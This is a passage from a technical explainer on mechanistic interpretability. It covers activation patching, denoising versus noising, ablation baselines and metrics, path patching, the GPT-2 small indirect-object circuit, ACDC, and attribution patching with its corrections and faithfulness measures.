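However, NLAs share a basic weakness with SAEs, which is that their training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations. NLAs sometimes invent details, such as quoting a phrase that never appeared in the text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of such false claims does not fall with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details become more common during training, even as the explanations become more useful for predicting the model's behavior. Chen instead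 trains the NLA to describe the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation, which slows the increase.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions to NLAs that reduce false claims and let the NLAs draw on several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks after an early improvement. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than invented quotations, which can easily be compared with the text. Anthropic therefore looks for general themes in the explanations instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm those themes with independent methods.

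## How does activation patching work?

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, is a standard way to test whether the model uses the information in that activation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Paris" and "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

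1. Clean run. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its activations.
2. Corrupted run. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record its output.
3. Patched run. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The activation might be the output of an attention head or an MLP block, or the whole residual stream vector at one token position. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. This takes some care because a single word can span several tokens. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

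*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without a machine learning background try activation patching. In its demonstration, copying the layer-20 vector at "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third for the same vector. The patch shows that the vector is enough to change the answer, which the logit lens can't show because it only reads the vector.

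### The score

Most patches move the answer only part of the way. To measure how far, researchers often use the logit difference, here the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", and compare it across the three runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run. The score is then (2.6 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.8, so the patch closes 80% of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The score can rise above 1, and it can fall below 0 if the patch makes "Rome" even more likely.

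The scores of different components need not add up to 1. Several components can each score 0.8, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a component holds 80% of the relevant information. The score is also unreliable when the two prompts give nearly the same logit difference. If the logit differences are only 0.1 apart, a negligible shift of 0.05 gives a score of 0.5.

Papers also differ in what they put into the formula and what they call the result. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses only the logit of the clean answer and calls the score "faithfulness", a word other researchers use for how well a whole circuit reproduces the model.

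### Two origins

The method has roots in causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease. Aspirin is a mediator, and the effect that passes through it is the drug's indirect effect.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. In their example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They used activation patching to find a neuron's indirect effect, keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving the neuron the value it had with "man". To find the direct effect,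 they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under both conditions, whereas they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

Vig and colleagues swapped "she" and "he" in sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. Patching the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so 10 well-chosen heads could match the total.

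Also in 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced the same operation under the name "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied a BERT model that predicted whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but if "not" is removed from both, the second sentence implies the first. A simple algorithm for this task would determine how the two nouns are related and reverse the result if the sentences contain "not".

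If BERT stores the relation between the nouns in a particular vector, replacing that vector with one from an example with the opposite relation should reverse the answer. Replacing it with one from an example with the same relation should leave the answer unchanged. Geiger and colleagues tried about 7 million replacements at one location, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which the replacements had the predicted results. If the replacements had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. But the largest group contains less than 4% of the examples, so the evidence supports only a partial match between BERT and the algorithm.

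### Sufficient or necessary?

The three-run procedure above is called denoising. It copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two tests are not symmetric and illustrates this with logic gates.

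Suppose components A and B both have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the model gives the clean answer when their combined output is 1. The table shows what happens when we patch only A. Patching only B gives the same results.

| Combined output | Denoising: clean A, corrupted B | Noising: corrupted A, clean B |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, so the clean answer does not return | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the clean answer disappears |
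| A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the clean answer returns | 0 OR 1 = 1, so the clean answer remains |

In the AND case, each component is necessary but not sufficient, so denoising one component at a time would miss both. In the OR case, each component is sufficient but not necessary, so noising one component at a time would miss both. The result of a patch therefore depends on the state of the unpatched components.

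Denoising can also make a late component seem solely responsible for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already includes the effect of the head. Restoring only the head does not, because the neuron still lacks the information about "Peace". With noising, however, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour.

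OR-like arrangements occur in real models. When researchers disable some attention heads, others partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this restored about 70% of the lost effect. Noising would then make the original head look much less important than it normally is.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between the two tests to tell such arrangements apart. They add a third type, the adder, in which each component contributes a separate amount to the output. Both tests detect the connections of an adder, so they classify connections as follows:

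- AND, if only noising detects the connection
- OR, if only denoising detects it
- Adder, if both detect it

The classification works only if the two tests are equally strict. If one has a higher threshold, it may miss part of an adder, so the connection gets the wrong label. In the language models studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked paths with different functions that were all needed. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss backups.

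### What should replace the activation?

The value for the replacement need not come from another prompt. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a study of an image model from November 2026, points out that researchers often leave this choice implicit, although it affects the result. The main options are:

| Replacement | How researchers obtain it | Main drawback |
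|---|---|---|
| Zero | They set the activation to 0 | The component may never produce a value near 0 in normal use |
| Mean | They average the activation over a dataset | The average may not resemble any real activation |
| Noise | They add random numbers to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of key tokens and run the model | The model never saw such inputs in training |
| Another prompt's value | They run the model on a similar prompt | The test covers only what differs between the prompts |

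Unlike with the other options, researchers usually apply noise to the input to create a corrupted run, and then restore clean activations one at a time.

The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score chatbot answers, warns that zero ablation is especially likely to produce activations outside the model's normal range. Mean ablation is somewhat easier to justify, since zero isn't a natural baseline for most components. But both methods remove everything the component contributes, including what the two prompts have in common.

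Patching can suggest that a component is decisive even when ablation suggests it is dispensable. Suppose two components each add 1 to the logit difference in the clean run and −0.5 in the corrupted run, and nothing else contributes. The logit difference is then 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. If we copy one component's clean value into the corrupted run, the logit difference becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the answer flips. If we instead ablate one component by setting it to zero, the logit difference becomes 1 in the clean run and −0.5 in the corrupted run, so neither answer changes.

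Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that this can happen whenever contributions add up. Patching a component changes the output by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, here 1.5, while removing it changes the output by the size of its contribution on one prompt, here 1 or 0.5. Neither effect limits the size of the other. For example, patching a component that adds 5 on both prompts would have no effect, but removing it would change the output by 5. Real networks contain nonlinear steps, and in small transformers the additive theory predicted the results less well where components interacted more strongly.

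### Which prompt should supply the value?

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend taking the value from another prompt, because this lets researchers vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. For "The Colosseum is in", they suggest three comparisons. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre helps find where the model handles the landmark. Using an Italian version of the prompt helps find where the model represents the language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" helps find what determines which fact the model recalls. As with the earlier prompts about France and Italy, none of these comparisons reveals what the two prompts share.

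*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, made three corrupted versions of "The number of a's in apple is". One changed the word to "ada", another changed the letter to "p", and the third changed both. Only comparing the original with the second version isolates where the model represents which letter to count. Wong and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions with two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changed the letter of the correct option and one that changed its content. Either change can alter the letter the model should give, but for different reasons.

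Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared five kinds of corruption in two models that control robots. They replaced words in the instruction with synonyms, more general terms or objects that were not in the scene, reversed directions such as "left", or deleted the instruction. Both models reacted relatively little to more general terms and absent objects, but strongly to missing instructions and especially to reversed directions. A researcher who tested only absent objects might have concluded that the models mostly ignore instructions.

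### How should we measure the change?

Probability is the most intuitive measure, but the same change in logit difference can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose only "Paris" and "Rome" are possible answers. Raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability of "Paris" from 27% to 73%. Raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. A component that always adds 2 to the logit difference would therefore look important in one run and nearly useless in another.

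The logit difference avoids this problem. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and apart from a rescaling step, the logit difference is a weighted sum of the entries of the stream's final vector. It is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of all city names equally. However, a patch can improve the score by damaging the model. In the invented example with logit differences of 4 and −3, a patch that destroyed all preference between the two cities would bring the difference to 0 and score 3/7, or about 0.43, without restoring any knowledge of Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell.

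A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's probabilities for all tokens, not just two:

KL = Σ P_clean(t) × log(P_clean(t) / P(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, P_clean is the probability in the clean run, and P is the probability in the run we compare with it. The divergence is 0 if the two runs give identical probabilities. Researchers measure how much a patch reduces it. KL divergence detects changes that the other measures miss, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

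Counting correct answers is usually a poor way to explore a model, because a patch that closes most of the gap may still leave the answer unchanged. It works better for checking a finished hypothesis.

Probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a common test case for interpretability. In this task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which made "John" the right answer. The probability of "Mary" was then only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant −0.027 or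 lower. One head known to work against the correct name had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected it.

### How much do these choices change the result?

Zhang and Nanda also tested how corruption and measurement affect claims about where a model recalls facts. They used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token, such as "Tower". When they corrupted the subject with noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced it with another subject, there was hardly a peak. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. This difference matters because Meng and colleagues used noise in 2022 to trace factual recall to the early and middle MLP layers.

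However, noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was given addition and subtraction problems, replacing the numbers produced a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did.

The choice of measure changed which token seemed most important. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

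| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token therefore mattered more than the middle ones according to probability, but less according to the logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing information. In the sentences about John and Mary, certain heads copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58, but with noise the weights were 0.26 for "Mary" and 0.21 for "John". Restoring a group of earlier heads brought the score back to 1.04 when the corruption was a changed name, but only to 0.49 when it was noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

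Even the choice of which words to corrupt made a large difference. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three known heads that copy the correct name, along with most of the earlier heads that direct them. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" to unrelated names revealed all three copying heads but none of the earlier ones. Both experiments used the logit difference as the metric. Both were valid, but either one alone would have missed a large part of the mechanism.

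Patching several layers together can also have a different effect from the sum of patching each one separately. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the highest effect of a joint patch was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects for groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The layers may perform a computation together, or a joint patch may stop corrupted information from passing between them. But in Vig and colleagues' pronoun test, the sum of the attention heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect.

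These comparisons show that results can depend heavily on the method, but they are weaker evidence about which method is right. For the sentences about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda used as a reference the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in 2022, also through patching experiments. They tested only denoising, on models with at most 6 billion parameters. Their advice to use similar prompts and the logit difference still seems sensible, because it avoids unnatural inputs and the distortions that come from measuring probability. Heimersheim and Nanda add that researchers should try several measures, which take little computation, and trust a result more when the measures agree.

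### Reading results by layer and position

Researchers often display patching results as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each cell contains the score from patching the residual stream at one position and layer. Some of these scores follow from how a transformer works, so we learn nothing new about the model from them.

With the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, copying the vectors for the whole subject before the first layer turns one prompt into the other, so the score must be 1. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token only from the vector at the last position, so copying that vector also gives 1 and copying any other gives 0. Tokens before the first difference between the prompts always score 0, because each vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so theirs are the same in both runs. The informative part of the grid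 is therefore the middle, which shows when the relevant information leaves the subject and which positions it passes through.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used such grids to study how models handle programs whose code and description disagree. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. In the first version, the code matched the function's name or comment. In the second, they changed the name or comment, for example from "even" to "odd", and in the third they changed the code instead. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted each function's output. Accuracy averaged 39.7 percentage points lower when code and description disagreed, and many of the wrong answers followed the misleading description.

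The researchers then patched the residual stream in both directions between matching and conflicting versions. One grid shows the scores for copying activations from a run with "odd" into a run with "even" in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. The score is high at the changed word in the early layers, at a 0 in the code's test for even numbers in later layers, and at the last token in the final layers.

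The same pattern appeared across 720 comparisons, covering all four models, both kinds of conflict and both directions:

| Position | Layer with the highest score (median) | Highest score (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed word or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| Selected tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The architecture nearly guarantees the scores of about 1 at the changed text and the last token. The scores at the tokens in between are more informative, because the model could have moved the information straight from the changed word to the last token. Instead, copying a vector at a token such as the 0, which is the same in both prompts, can shift the answer about halfway. By the middle layers, that vector must contain information about "odd" or "even" that later layers use.

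The 0.52 figure is somewhat inflated, though, because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted an intermediate token only if it scored at least 0.3, and they took the score from its best layer. Comparisons had a mean of 3.67 such tokens but a median of one, so a minority had many. The researchers also checked that the results did not depend on pairs with a very small gap between the two runs, and found similar patterns in both patching directions.

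A grid like this shows where to look, but not which feature in a vector matters or which attention heads brought it there. As a next step, Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest path patching, which limits a patch to a chosen route through the network.

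## How do interventions trace a whole circuit?

Activation patching normally changes what every later component receives from the patched one. Path patching changes only what one component sends to another and holds the other paths fixed, so it can show how the parts of a circuit connect.

### Patching one connection

Suppose component A writes a number to the residual stream, component B reads that number and writes double it, and the logit difference is the sum of the two numbers. A writes 1 in the clean run, so the logit difference is 1 + 2 = 3, and 0 in the corrupted run, so the logit difference is 0. The table shows what happens if we start from the clean run and use A's corrupted value on some of its routes.

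| Where A's corrupted value goes | A's direct contribution | B's contribution | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Everywhere (ordinary patching) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only to the output | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only to B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A therefore contributes 1 directly and 2 through B. Ordinary patching measures only the total, which can hide a connection. If B wrote −1 times the number it read, the two routes would cancel and patching A everywhere would change nothing. Path patching would still find an effect of 1 on the direct route and −1 on the route through B.

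Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this method to find how one attention head (the sender) affects another component (the receiver). It takes four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and store all activations.
2. Run an altered prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output from the altered prompt, hold every other head at its original output, and record what the receiver would take in.
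4. Run the original prompt again, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

The MLP blocks compute their outputs as usual in the third run, so a "direct" route can pass through them but not through other heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) later extended the method to arbitrary sets of paths.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

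Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the two-name task from the last section. Given "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to", the model should answer "Mary". A simple algorithm for the task is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

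The circuit they found has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Tell the token after the first "John" which token came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
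| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send a similar signal, but attend to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring this signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
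| Backup name mover heads | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | Take over if the name movers are disabled |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. To make the altered prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice. They first patched the route from each head to the output at the last position. Replacing the signal from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while replacing the signal from 10.7 or 11.10 increased it.

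To check what the first three heads do, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens whose scores rose most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These heads therefore copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers next investigated why the heads attend to "Mary".

Where a head attends depends partly on its query, so the researchers patched the routes from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. This revealed the four S-inhibition heads. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

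The S-inhibition heads send both the name to avoid and its position, and position has the larger effect. The researchers separated the two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Outputs from sentences with the first two names in the opposite order lowered it to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit.

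The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so something at that token must already indicate where the first "John" was. Patching the routes into their values (the vectors they copy from that token) revealed two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Patching the routes into their keys revealed three more heads with similar but less clear attention patterns.

Induction heads usually continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, they find B and raise its score. They rely on previous token heads, which record at B that A came before it. Patching the routes into the induction heads' keys revealed two previous token heads. In this circuit, however, the induction heads' output serves as a pointer to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does this.

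### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three different names, and applied three criteria:

- Faithfulness. The circuit should perform like the full model. Its logit difference was 0.46 lower, so it kept 87% of the original 3.56.
- Completeness. The circuit and the model should still perform alike after losing the same heads, whichever heads those are. Random sets of heads and whole classes gave small gaps, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.
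- Minimality. Every head in the circuit should matter, at least once some others are gone. Each head passed, but the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 0.04, or 1% of the original.

Faithfulness alone can't detect missing backups. If a model has two mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them performs perfectly. Disabling that mechanism in both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because only the model still works. The large gaps suggest that the circuit lacks something the model can use, but Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets of heads that produced them, which mixed several classes.

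They also tested a simpler 13-head circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. One likely reason is that leaving out heads that lower the logit difference offsets leaving out heads that raise it. The simpler circuit did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

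All of these tests left the MLP blocks intact. Removing any single block after the first had little effect on the logit difference, but removing all of them lowered it to −1.1. The circuit thus explains how attention heads route information about the names, but not what the MLP blocks do to that information.

If the explanation is right and the model avoids repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it wrongly choose "John" more often. After the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

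A later audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports that GPT-2 small is only 79.7% accurate on this task. The figure is lower than 99.3%, presumably because the model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still rank another word above both. The circuit explains the choice between the names, which is only part of answering correctly.

It is also unclear how well the explanation carries over to larger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

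### Pruning edge by edge

Finding this circuit took many experiments and a lot of human judgement. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for connections in the model's computational graph, where the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks.

ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the clean signal with the corrupted one and uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions move from the original. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it keeps the edge. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

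One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the published circuit.

ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC discards the one it visits first and keeps the other, so the final circuit doesn't show that a backup exists.

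ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the correct answer. It failed to find the negative name movers when it used logit difference as the measure, and it found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to such settings and fails under some of them.

### Estimating every patch at once

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests, and larger models make this impractical. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

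estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation moves away from its clean value. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds it for every activation in a single pass. If an activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 = −1. For a vector, we multiply each entry's change by its gradient and add the products.

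*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this formula to edges and kept those with the largest estimates, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But in a model small enough to run every patch, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects.

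Rough estimates can still separate important edges from unimportant ones, but attribution patching can miss an important component completely. It assumes that the output changes along a straight line, and attention weights don't change that way. If we vary only one key, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that position's score relative to the others. Suppose a patch lowers s from 5 to −1. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.269, a change of −0.724. Attribution patching estimates a change of only −0.04, because it uses the gradient at s = 5, where the curve is almost flat and the gradient is 0.0066.

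The linear estimate can also be too large. If s starts at 0, where the curve is steepest, and falls to −6, the estimated change is −1.5 and the true change is about −0.5.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a worse failure in small transformers. By the end of training, the estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects of patching.

### Repairing the estimate

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) handles flat attention curves by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

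They also address errors from cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component looks unimportant. To counter this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries much of the indirect effect reveals the direct effect. They then run real patches on the highest-ranked components to remove false positives.

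*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Five blends were enough in practice. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence as the measure, unlike EAP, which takes its gradients in the clean run, where the divergence from the clean run is at its minimum and every gradient is zero.

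A third approach adds a term for curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the later network responds to the patch. Correcting only for the curve of the patched neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They instead add

½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation and H describes how the gradient itself changes, taking the whole later network into account. They divide the size of this term by the size of the linear estimate to get a reliability score. Values near 1 or above are a warning that the linear estimate may be badly wrong. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one.

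The table applies these ideas directly to the attention weight with s falling from 5 to −1.

| Method | Estimated change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.04 |
| Average of five gradients | −0.60 |
| One curvature correction | −0.16 |
| Curvature correction in five steps | −0.74 |
| True change | −0.72 |

The reliability score here is about 3, so the linear estimate is correctly flagged as unreliable. The estimate is still far off after a single correction because the curve bends so much along the way.

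### How large and reliable are the resulting circuits?

Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with only 1 to 2% of its edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1 to 2% is roughly 325 to 650, fewer than the 1,041 in the hand-made circuit for indirect objects. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Both methods' circuits overlapped about equally with the published ones, so a large overlap doesn't guarantee that a circuit works. Circuits based on real patches sometimes did better than both.

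By June 2026, researchers could estimate the effects of components in much larger models. Zhang and Wang tested models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their corrections removed up to 82% of the error on Llama-3.1-8B. The corresponding calculation with averaged gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task at that size. Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with a poor reliability score.

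Better estimates don't necessarily give a correct circuit, though. Zhang and Wang cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that results are unstable when the prompts or settings change. To test whether their corrections helped recover circuits, they used the published circuits for indirect objects and for years as the reference, so any mistakes in those circuits also affect the tests. Each component's score also comes from patching it alone, which ignores how components interact.

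### How much does the score depend on the test?

Even for a fixed circuit, faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the circuit for indirect objects. The original 87% came from replacing whole heads with their average outputs, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Several reasonable changes gave different results:

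- Replacing edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. With the circuit's own edges and token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of an average gave lower scores.
- Ignoring the token positions and replacing each outside head or edge everywhere also gave lower scores.

The high score for edges is troubling because this was arguably the fairest test of the original hypothesis, which specified edges and positions. A score far above 100% means the circuit's output favors the correct name much more strongly than the model's does.

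The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3, averaging first gives 1.65/2.05, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 300%)/2, or about 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which produced the lower score for their circuit too. Their circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, a few of which scored tens of thousands of percent.

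Some of these differences arise because the procedures measure different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built by hand to calculate what share of the characters so far are x's. One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing its signal with one from another input changes nothing, so this method excludes the edge from the circuit, while setting the signal to zero destroys the position information, so that method includes it. ACDC had seemed to fail on this model because researchers had searched for the circuit with the first method and checked the result against a circuit defined by the second. It recovered the circuit perfectly when the same method was used for both.

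Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only for the part that chooses between the two names. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the ablation exactly, testing edges if the hypothesis is about edges, and reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

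A high score is also weaker evidence if the search for the circuit optimised it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts it as an advantage that researchers can use KL divergence both to find a circuit and to judge it. Using one measure for both probably produces better scores, but it makes independent tests more important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for several kinds of evidence together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

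Well-known circuits are also a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that appears to rediscover a circuit may be recalling it from published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads from the literature but misattributes the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

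## When does an intervention confirm an explanation?

Patching can show that a model's answer depends on an activation without showing what the model computes there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Their example is the zebra finch, whose song is disrupted when one region of its brain is suddenly silenced but recovers after a permanent lesion there. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so the loss of song reveals little about what the silenced region does.

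To confirm an explanation of what a component does, researchers need predictions that would fail if the explanation were wrong. Causal abstraction is the main framework for producing them. Researchers write the explanation as a simple algorithm, change a value inside it, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether their outputs match.

### Adding three numbers

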